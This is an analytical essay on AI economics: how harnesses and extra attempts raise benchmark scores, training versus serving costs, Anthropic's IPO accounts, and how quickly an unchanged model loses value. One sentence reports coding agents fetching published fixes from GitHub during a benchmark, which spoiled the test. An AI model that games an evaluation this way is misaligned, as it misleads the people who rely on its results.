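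thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has now published one direct measure of the steps between models, the improvement in its pretraining perplexity over time. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss, and lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI called on other developers to publish the same figures. If they do, outsiders could check whether a jump in test scores came with a better base model or only with better post-training.

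## How much better an existing model gets without retraining

In September 2026, the same trained model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on one benchmark on the same day. Almost all of the difference came from the harness around the model. With reasoning effort at its maximum in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. If gains like this were common, a developer could sell a much better product without training a new model.

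### One model, two harnesses

The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of a full run at each of six levels of reasoning effort. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
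|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

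OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July why this matters. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. This is also why Astra's better scores cost less. On games that both harnesses solved, the provider's harness used about half as many tokens.

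ARC Prize uses results from the standard harness to compare models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface and requires it to manage its own memory. The provider's harness shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the provider's harness against Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

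A rough comparison of the two models also suggests that training raised scores more than the harness did. Sol scored 38.3% with the better settings, well below Astra's 62.7% without them. The two scores come from different games, but Sol's standard score was lower on the leaderboard's games than on the public ones, so a comparison on the same games would probably show a wider gap.

OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so customers there had the harness gain before the benchmark measured it.

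### Paying for more attempts

Other systems get better results from a model by running it many times. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a program for an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles in the same series. The program collects up to 29 candidate solutions, using text, pictures of the puzzle, and code that the model writes. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates and choose two final answers.

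The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 alone, at its extra-high setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90. The system gained 20 points but cost about 20 times as much per task, or roughly $185 for each additional task solved. Land thinks failed requests inflated the bill, and a run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 per task, which is still about ten times the cost of GPT-5.2 alone. Spending more doesn't guarantee a large gain, since GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72 per task and scored only 54.2%.

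This was a single run, and it isn't a pure test of one fixed model because 7 of the 29 candidates came from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5.

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is a similar case. A coordinating agent splits a problem among other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, while reviewer agents look for errors. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) report in *AI co-mathematician* that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath maths benchmark. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. The team did no special training, although the system can also call Gemini Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer.

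Zheng and colleagues don't say how much the extra 29 points cost, only that the system "likely" costs more to run. The system had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, while Gemini alone ran in Epoch AI's harness, which has a hard token limit. So part of the gap may come from the token limit rather than from how the agents work together.

Extra computation may also explain some of the improvement from cheaper additions. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives Codex prompts that make it stop and report difficulties while it plays ARC-AGI-3. Within each setup, the versions that scored higher also cost more. However, higher scores could themselves raise the cost, because an agent that reaches a new level then spends tokens playing it.

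### What a change of harness usually adds

Most users don't have a harness that discards the model's memory, or $39 to spend on a puzzle. They choose between finished products, which often differ only slightly.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. They also repeated runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. No harness was consistently best. On the larger task set, 8 of 12 differences between harnesses were within 5 points, and on the hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. But one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Costs differed between harnesses by under 10% for some models and by a factor of 3 to 4 for another.

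Differences are larger on harder work. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | Lowest score in any harness | Highest score in any harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31.7% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% |

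Astra's best result cost $4.66 per task. In another harness, it scored 52.4%, 8 points lower, at $19.94 per task. Each result counts one run per task, so that difference is five tasks and could be chance. Claude Opus 5's 27-point range is 17 tasks, which is probably not chance. Even in its best harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored far below Astra's worst result, so the choice of harness didn't make up for a much weaker model.

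The big gaps often come from something that interferes with the model's work. Li and colleagues found 34 runs in a harness called PI that hung on a final command because the harness's shell had no default time limit. Liu and Han link the 8-to-9-point deficit they found to answers that the harness didn't continue after they hit a length limit. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on another coding benchmark in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

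Once the obstacles are gone, further engineering seems to add less. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain on a fixed model and nearly doubled token use. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), three models built AI agents with and without a stage for improving them. That stage had no detectable effect, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a gain of several points. But in *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness that adapts using records of earlier runs scored 80.6% on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.3-Codex, 8.4 points above the Codex harness.

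Some harness gains also depend on a newer model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini that improved its results more than those it wrote for itself. A developer with only the old model would have missed part of that gain.

New models don't always add much either. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved 36, 35 and 35 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in three runs. Its successor, Opus 5.5, solved 36, 37 and 36.

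### Tasks no harness rescues

A better harness can make a model succeed more often on tasks it could already do sometimes, or let it do tasks it never could. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by running each task up to 128 times and counting how many tasks a model solved at least once.

In a legal test, a 20-billion-parameter model with an optimised harness scored 16 points higher on first attempts than a 120-billion-parameter model from the same family. After 64 attempts, the small model had solved 56% of the tasks and the large one 60%. The harness had mostly made the small model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. On hard questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 71% at least once with the basic harness and 71% to 73% with the optimised ones. A 32-billion-parameter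 model with the basic harness solved 78%.

A harness can still help a model solve new tasks when the model lacks information. On one HotpotQA question, the basic harness repeated its first search and never found the necessary page in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for a name it had just found, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

Land's system produced no correct candidate answers for 23 of the 167 puzzles in the public set, though the judges solved one of those by combining parts of several wrong answers. Many of the others seemed to need a long chain of dependent steps, and running the same models again would probably have produced more wrong answers.

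An old model also lacks facts from after its training cutoff, but a search tool can supply them, and models readily use one. Liu and Han had to disconnect their agents from the internet because, in 71% of early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agents fetched the published fix from GitHub. That spoiled the test, but it shows that a model can find and apply text that wasn't in its training data. But the model has to detect when it needs to search, and the developer pays for it to read the material again in each new session.

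### Gains measured in training compute

Percentage-point gains are hard to compare across benchmarks, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to reach the same score without the improvement. A gain of 5 on a benchmark means that the improvement raised the model's score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

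They reviewed published techniques, and most had gains above 5. These four show how differently the costs fall.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Agents that plan and learn from mistakes | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
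| A trained checker that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

Only step-by-step prompting and the agents leave all of the model's parameters unchanged. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They warn that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others, whereas more pretraining usually improves performance broadly.

Epoch AI's later *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models had an advantage on three maths and science tests equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute. OpenAI had trained o1 further with reinforcement learning, so this isn't a gain from a fixed model. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the recent improvement comes from the extra compute models use when they answer.

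The ECI scores in the previous section are a more general measure. OpenAI's "pro" versions scored 1.8 to 3.0 points higher than the ordinary ones, which equals about 7 to 11 weeks of frontier progress.

Step-by-step reasoning also shows how training can build a harness's gains into the model itself. It began as a prompt that anyone could add, and developers then trained models to do it unprompted. Land expected something similar to happen with his own system, and reported that new models were already narrowing its lead at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* likewise predicts that developers will train agents to work together, replacing setups that rely on elaborate prompts.

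Training can't always teach a model everything a harness adds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained student models to imitate a teacher model that had a harness. Students of the same size as the teacher performed worse than it did, but the gap narrowed or closed when the students were larger, the reasoning was longer or the harness was simpler. A complicated harness may therefore remain somewhat useful until the next, larger model is available.

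### When training costs less than serving

A developer can pay for quality once, in training, or again with every request. A simple formula shows the trade-off. As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while T is the number of tokens the model processes for users over its lifetime. Serving one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N per token, because the program also has to calculate how to adjust every parameter. The total is roughly

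6ND + 2NT

Serving a model takes more total compute than training it once the tokens served (T) exceed three times the training tokens (D). Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it reaches that point after serving 4.2 trillion. The formula leaves out the extra compute needed for long conversations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters used.

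A harness that makes a model write ten times as much multiplies most of T by ten. In contrast, a smaller model that trains for longer uses more compute up front but less per token. The next table lists smaller models with the same predicted loss as Chinchilla, based on the corrected scaling law from earlier. Totals are in units of 10^24 operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training | Total after serving 1 trillion tokens | After 10 trillion | After 100 trillion |
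|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.99 | 14.6 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.47 | 7.8 |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 6.2 |

The largest model is cheapest for light use, the middle one after 10 trillion tokens of use, and the smallest after 100 trillion. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion with a fuller calculation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They advise developers who expect about a billion requests to train a smaller model for longer than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule suggests. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of so much extra data, so the smallest model in the table would probably need more training than the table shows.

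The same reasoning applies to money. If training costs F and the new model saves s per task at equal quality, it pays for itself after F/s tasks. A model that costs $1 billion to train and saves $0.50 per task breaks even after 2 billion tasks. That number is harder to reach if the model stays useful for only a short time.

| Saving per task | Tasks to break even | Tasks a day over 4 months | Over 1 year | Over 2 years |
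|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 20 billion | 164 million | 55 million | 27 million |
| $0.50 | 2 billion | 16 million | 5.5 million | 2.7 million |
| $5 | 200 million | 1.6 million | 550,000 | 270,000 |
| $37 | 27 million | 220,000 | 74,000 | 37,000 |

The four-month column matches GPT-5's time as OpenAI's flagship. The bottom row uses the difference in cost between Land's system and GPT-5.2 alone. If a new model could match his score at GPT-5.2's price, the savings would cover the cost of training after relatively few tasks. But few customers would pay $39 for a puzzle, so there could be few tasks that save that much.

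The table is based on a constant saving per task. If serving becomes cheaper for everyone, the old model's extra attempts get cheaper too, and the saving shrinks. With 5.5 million tasks a day and an initial saving of $0.50 per task that halves every six months, the developer would recover only about $720 million, however long it kept the model.

The other large assumption is that the old and new models do the task equally well. If the old model can't do a task at any price, there is no serving cost to save, and the new model is worth whatever customers will pay to have the task done. For tasks both models can do, the developer keeps the saving only if competition doesn't force it to lower its prices.

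## What company accounts show about training and serving costs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that an AI company can lose money even though each of its models is profitable. In a simplified example he gave in 2025, a company spends $100 million training a model, which brings in $200 million the following year. During that year, the company also spends $1 billion training a second model. The second model brings in $2 billion the year after, while the company spends $10 billion on a third.

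If each model were a separate business, every one would double its money. The third model's revenue assumes that the pattern continues.

| Model | Training cost | Revenue the next year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| Second | $1 billion | $2 billion | +$1 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | $20 billion | +$10 billion |

The company's yearly accounts show something quite different, because they set each model's revenue against the cost of the next one.

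| Year | Revenue | Training cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4, if training stays at $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

Suppose each model earns r times its training cost and costs k times as much to train as the one before. In the year when a model that cost c earns its revenue, the company takes in rc and spends kc training the next model, so its result is rc − kc. The company loses money whenever k is larger than r. In Amodei's example, r = 2 and k = 10.

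The example assumes that revenue will be twice the training cost, and it leaves out serving costs, staff, failed experiments and competition. Serving costs alone could turn each model's profit into a loss, because covering the training cost takes half of the model's revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic had 12% of its revenue left after serving costs in the first half of 2025. At that margin, the $100 million model would have earned back $24 million. A year later the margin was 85%, and the same model would have earned back $170 million.

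### What Anthropic filed

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and added third-quarter results on 2 November. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share, at which its own sale of 956 million shares raises about $79 billion before fees.

The table shows figures from filings, in billions of dollars, as reported by NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), Tom's Hardware and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The third-quarter compute figure is the nine-month total minus the first-half total.

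| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 9.86 |
| Cost of revenue | 1.02 | 2.38 | |
| Operating result | −2.14 | −0.69 | −0.57 |

Cost of revenue is what Anthropic spends to run Claude for paying customers. It roughly doubled in a year while revenue rose 14-fold.

Headlines about the filing often gave a much larger loss, $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become worth more to their holders, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss even though it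 pays nothing. Its operating result is therefore a much better guide to whether the business makes money. By the end of September, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. CNN Chile attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program. Short-term compute costs considerably more than compute on the company's long-term contracts. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, but its revenue per dollar of compute still fell from $2.08 to about $1.72.

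### How much goes to research

The filing gives Anthropic's total spending on compute and its cost of serving paying customers, which differ by $6.57 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most $0.64 billion of this. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

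Tom's Hardware also estimates that 66% of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year, or about $10.8 billion, remained after serving costs, marketing and the fees of partners such as cloud platforms that resell Claude. This remainder is Anthropic's contribution.

These estimates allow a rough test of Amodei's argument. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. A year later, its contribution was about nine times that amount, and its research compute had grown about fivefold. So r was about 9 and k about 5, which put Anthropic in a much better position than the company in Amodei's example.

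That comparison leaves out staff and assumes that research pays off after exactly a year. A stricter test uses all of Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025, which Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts at $12.65 billion. The contribution from the first half of 2026 covers about 85% of that, and the remaining $1.9 billion is only 11% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic very probably recovered its 2025 spending within the first nine months of 2026. But research done in 2026 produced part of that contribution. More than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old (see the first section), and Anthropic must have paid for much of their training in 2026.

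### Whether stopping would have paid

If Anthropic had stopped training at the start of 2026, it would have saved its research compute and lost some contribution as customers left. Over those six months, stopping pays if

f × 10.8 < 5.9

where f is the share of contribution lost and the amounts are in billions of dollars. Stopping therefore pays only if contribution falls by less than about 55%.

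A company that stopped training would also need far fewer researchers. The reports on the filing don't include total research expense, but the other figures set an upper limit on it. Revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion mean that total operating expenses were $16.98 billion. Subtracting $2.38 billion for serving and about $3.2 billion for sales and marketing leaves about $11.4 billion for research and administration together.

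That is more than the whole contribution. On this basis, stopping would have improved Anthropic's operating result even if every customer had left, but this only restates that the company made an operating loss. The true saving is smaller because Anthropic would still need some administration to serve its customers. Some of the cost is also share-based pay, which uses no cash. Anthropic's adjusted results, which exclude share-based pay and similar items, imply that these items totalled about $2.2 billion in the half-year.

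| What Anthropic would save by stopping | Saving | Fall in contribution at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute, if a fifth of it is internal use that continues | $4.7 billion | 44% |
| All research compute | $5.9 billion | 55% |
| Research and administration, if all the non-cash items fall there | $9.2 billion | 86% |
| All research and administration | $11.4 billion | 106% |

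The 55% threshold is probably too low because it leaves out researchers' pay. A threshold of around 70% or 80% seems more realistic. Few companies lose that much business in six months, so over that period a developer would probably have saved more money by stopping training than it lost in sales.

The calculation is very different over two years, because the savings start at once while customers leave gradually and the company misses out on growth. Suppose contribution falls by 30% every six months after Anthropic stops. The table compares this with continuing, and counts only research compute as a saving. In the middle column, the company would not have grown if it had continued. In the last column, its contribution and research compute would both have grown by 50% every six months.

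| Months after stopping | Contribution in the latest half-year | Total gain from stopping, no growth otherwise | Total gain from stopping, 50% growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $7.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 12 | $5.3 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 18 | $3.7 billion | $2.0 billion | −$6.4 billion |
| 24 | $2.6 billion | −$0.2 billion | −$20.1 billion |

In both cases, stopping training looks good after six months and bad after two years. The growth in the last column is slow by Anthropic's recent standards, since its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Much of what a company would lose by stopping is therefore future revenue.

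But growth could slow even if Anthropic keeps training. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. If contribution would have stayed flat with continued training, and would fall by only 10% every six months without it, stopping would leave Anthropic ahead for about eight years. The answer therefore depends mostly on how quickly customers would leave, which Anthropic's accounts can't show because it has never stopped training.

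### OpenAI and the cost of a short life

OpenAI has postponed its own listing until at least 2027 and hasn't published comparable accounts, so outsiders rely on estimates. The analysis of GPT-5 by Sevilla and colleagues comes closest to testing Amodei's example, because it follows one group of models over its commercial life.

By one estimate, OpenAI took in about $6 billion during GPT-5's four months as its flagship and had about $3 billion left after paying for the compute to serve customers. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. If GPT-5 had kept earning at the same rate after compute costs, it would have needed almost seven months to cover that spending, even before marketing and staff costs.

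GPT-5 may still have been a good investment, because some of the $5 billion went to research that later models also used, and many of the customers it attracted stayed after OpenAI replaced it. The estimate shows how much Amodei's example depends on a model earning for a full year. It also makes OpenAI's decision to replace GPT-5 so soon look odd, unless OpenAI expected to lose customers by keeping it or to earn more from its successor.

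OpenAI's margin of about 50% on GPT-5 is well below Anthropic's 85%, but the two figures cover different periods. Anthropic's margin rose by more than 70 percentage points in a year, so OpenAI's may also have changed a lot since 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to serving and about $5 billion to research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments, other research, and models that OpenAI never released, rather than the final training runs of models it did release.

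A developer could therefore spend less without stopping, by cutting most of its experiments and training new models with methods it already knows or that others have published. If Anthropic's research compute is split in a similar way, the final runs behind the models it sells cost far less than $5.9 billion per half-year. Cutting experiments would make it harder to find more efficient methods, and a developer at the frontier often has nobody to copy. The option would still suit a company that is content to stay slightly behind.

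Anthropic and OpenAI are both increasing their compute spending. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at 3x a year. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those figures include serving, so they don't show how fast training costs alone are rising.

### Contracts that outlast a decision to stop

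Most of Anthropic's compute contracts don't let it stop paying when it stops using the compute, although the break-even calculation assumes it can. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by 10 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, and payments continue through 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that the company expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that don't fix an amount.

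Tom's Hardware lists the exit terms of the main deals. These are the five largest with an amount stated in the filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
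| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver |

Anthropic's commitments are less binding than their total suggests, because it could end the SpaceXAI contract in the spring or summer of 2027. At full delivery, that contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is about three times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on research compute in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic stopped training, ending this one contract would save more than that research had cost.

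Until then, Anthropic could use its research chips to serve customers. According to the prospectus, "customer demand exceeds available compute", so customers would probably pay for some of that capacity. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving brought in almost $7 of revenue. The next dollar would surely bring in less, since Anthropic presumably served its most valuable customers first, but even a much lower return would be attractive. It might also have avoided some of the $5 billion it spent on short-term compute in the third quarter.

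This makes stopping more attractive in the short run than the 55% figure suggests. It also means Anthropic chose to give research about two thirds of its compute while it had customers it couldn't fully serve. Its managers evidently expect research to be worth more than the sales they gave up. They may be wrong, and a company raising money on the promise of growth has other reasons to invest heavily. But giving up those sales would be a costly choice if they thought the existing models would keep selling just as well.

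The commitments make it harder to stop for good. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month before. If sales and marketing take 19% of that, as they did in the first half, about $65 billion is left, which is less than the $70.7 billion in commitments due over the year to September 2027, even before paying staff. Another month like October would close that gap, but payments keep rising afterwards. CNN Chile reports that about $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030.

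About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from usage-based sales, according to NDTV Profit, and two customers provided about a fifth of the total. The company must pay for much of its compute even if those customers leave. A developer with compute contracts like these needs its revenue to grow, and if growth depends on better models, it has to keep training. This is partly because it chose to buy so much compute, and a company with smaller commitments could stop training at much lower cost.

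### Margins that earlier training paid for

The 85% margin also depends on how Anthropic allocates its compute costs. It runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it splits the cost between serving, training and research. If $1 billion that it counted as research in the first half actually went to serving, the margin after serving was 79% and the break-even falls from 55% to 51%. If it was $2 billion, the margin was 73% and the break-even falls to 45%. Even then, revenue would have been well above the cost of serving.

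Free use is harder to classify because it costs money to serve and brings in no direct revenue, but some free users later become paying customers. The $0.64 billion is an upper limit. If free use cost nothing, research compute would be $6.57 billion and the break-even would be 61%.

A more basic objection is that Anthropic's prices depend on continued training. It can charge almost $7 for each dollar it spends on serving because few other companies can match its model. Earlier training created that advantage, which shrinks as rivals train better models. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it might keep all of its customers and still lose much of its contribution, because it would have to charge them less.

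On the first-half figures, about $15 of every $100 of revenue goes to serving and $19 to sales and marketing, leaving a contribution of $66. If Anthropic cuts its prices by 40% and its customers use Claude as much as before, revenue falls to $60 but serving still costs $15. If sales and marketing costs shrink in proportion to revenue, since partners take a share of sales, contribution falls to about $34, or by almost half. If those costs stay at $19, it falls to $26, or by about 60%. A price cut of between 36% and 45%, depending on how much those costs shrink, would reduce contribution by 55%, the break-even point.

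Cuts of that size already happen. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, released about two months earlier, because it has a lower price and is more efficient. If a rival had released Opus 5.5 instead, Anthropic would have had to cut the price of Opus 5 by about 40% just to match its cost per task.

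## What happens to a developer that falls behind or pauses

A developer that stops training can keep selling the same product, but it loses value as rivals release better models and cheaper equivalents. Some of these models are open-weight, so any hosting company can run them and sell access for little more than the cost of the hardware.

### How quickly an unchanged model loses value

On the ECI, another company typically overtook OpenAI's record-holding models within three or four months. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at 6 to 12 months. That figure is an analyst's opinion, and it understates what a developer loses by stopping, because a half-life implies that the lead never fully disappears, when in fact rivals eventually pass a model that doesn't improve.

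Open-weight models still trail on hard tasks, such as the command-line tasks described earlier. But DeepSeek's ECI scores rose about as fast as the frontier during 2025, so its lag stayed roughly constant. If a developer stopped training, such models would catch up after a delay about equal to its lead when it stopped.

The price of a fixed level of capability falls quickly, based on average prices paid in 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives apps and programmers access to hundreds of models.

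| Model | Released | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $34.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 (updated version) | March 2025 | $0.39 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | $34.97 |

Both of the cheap models are stronger than the original GPT-4, so the price of getting at least GPT-4's quality fell by a factor of roughly 9 to 18 each year, depending on the model. The most expensive model, GPT-5 Pro, costs about as much per token as GPT-4.

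Prices per token can mislead because a reasoning model may use many more tokens to finish the same task. Estimates closer to what customers pay disagree widely. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less per task than Opus 5. If such a cut came every two months, the price per task would fall 21-fold in a year. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by only about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. At that rate, its average prices would fall by about 13% a year.

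Anthropic's average price hardly falls, while the price of a fixed capability falls much faster. This makes sense if customers keep moving to newer models, because Anthropic can sell them a better model for nearly the same price. A developer that stopped training would have no newer model to sell, so it would have to cut its prices in line with the faster decline.

### Who switches and who stays

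*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, knew which model handled each request and how many tokens it used, but did not have the text.

The researchers grouped each model's users by the month they started, then counted how many came back in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. People who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were among the most loyal, with about 40% still active in the fifth month. People who started using the same models later were less loyal. The researchers think the first model to do a job well attracts users who build software around it and then have little reason to switch. By the time later users arrive, the model has lost that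 advantage.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never had a loyal group of users. Some DeepSeek users left and returned after two or three months, probably because they found the alternatives no better for their purposes.

If a whole company lost customers as fast as the most loyal groups of users shrank, it would lose 60% in five months and perhaps two thirds in six. At about that level of loss, it would no longer have made financial sense for Anthropic to stop training new models in the first half of 2026. But these figures probably overstate the danger, because they track each model separately and count a user who moves to the same company's next model as lost. They also give someone who tried a model once the same weight as a business that depends on it.

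*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) looked more directly at where users go, using daily data on 249 OpenRouter models from January to April 2025. It compared usage before and after three model releases. All three new models gained users rapidly, and the initial jump settled within a few weeks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of DeepSeek and GPT-4o did not obviously change. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew without an obvious fall in the use of any comparable model, which suggests they brought new uses to the platform. So a new model can replace its developer's older one, or expand the market, without taking much from rivals. Much of Anthropic's revenue from its newest models may also come from customers who switched from older Claude models.

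Developers didn't necessarily lose customers when their models scored lower on benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude was still used more, although Google was limiting access to Gemini's free version at the time. Fradkin concludes that models differ in ways that benchmarks don't measure, so a company without the best model can still charge more than its costs.

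He also found that popular apps use several models at once. This protects a developer that falls slightly behind, because an app can keep using that developer's model for the jobs it does best. But the app can also shift most of its work to other models without replacing its whole system.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. In April 2025, customers spent just over $200,000 a day there on all models combined, about 3% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of that year. Its data exclude ChatGPT's own app and most large companies' direct contracts, and they overrepresent programming and role-play. People who choose a platform built for switching between models probably switch more than most customers.

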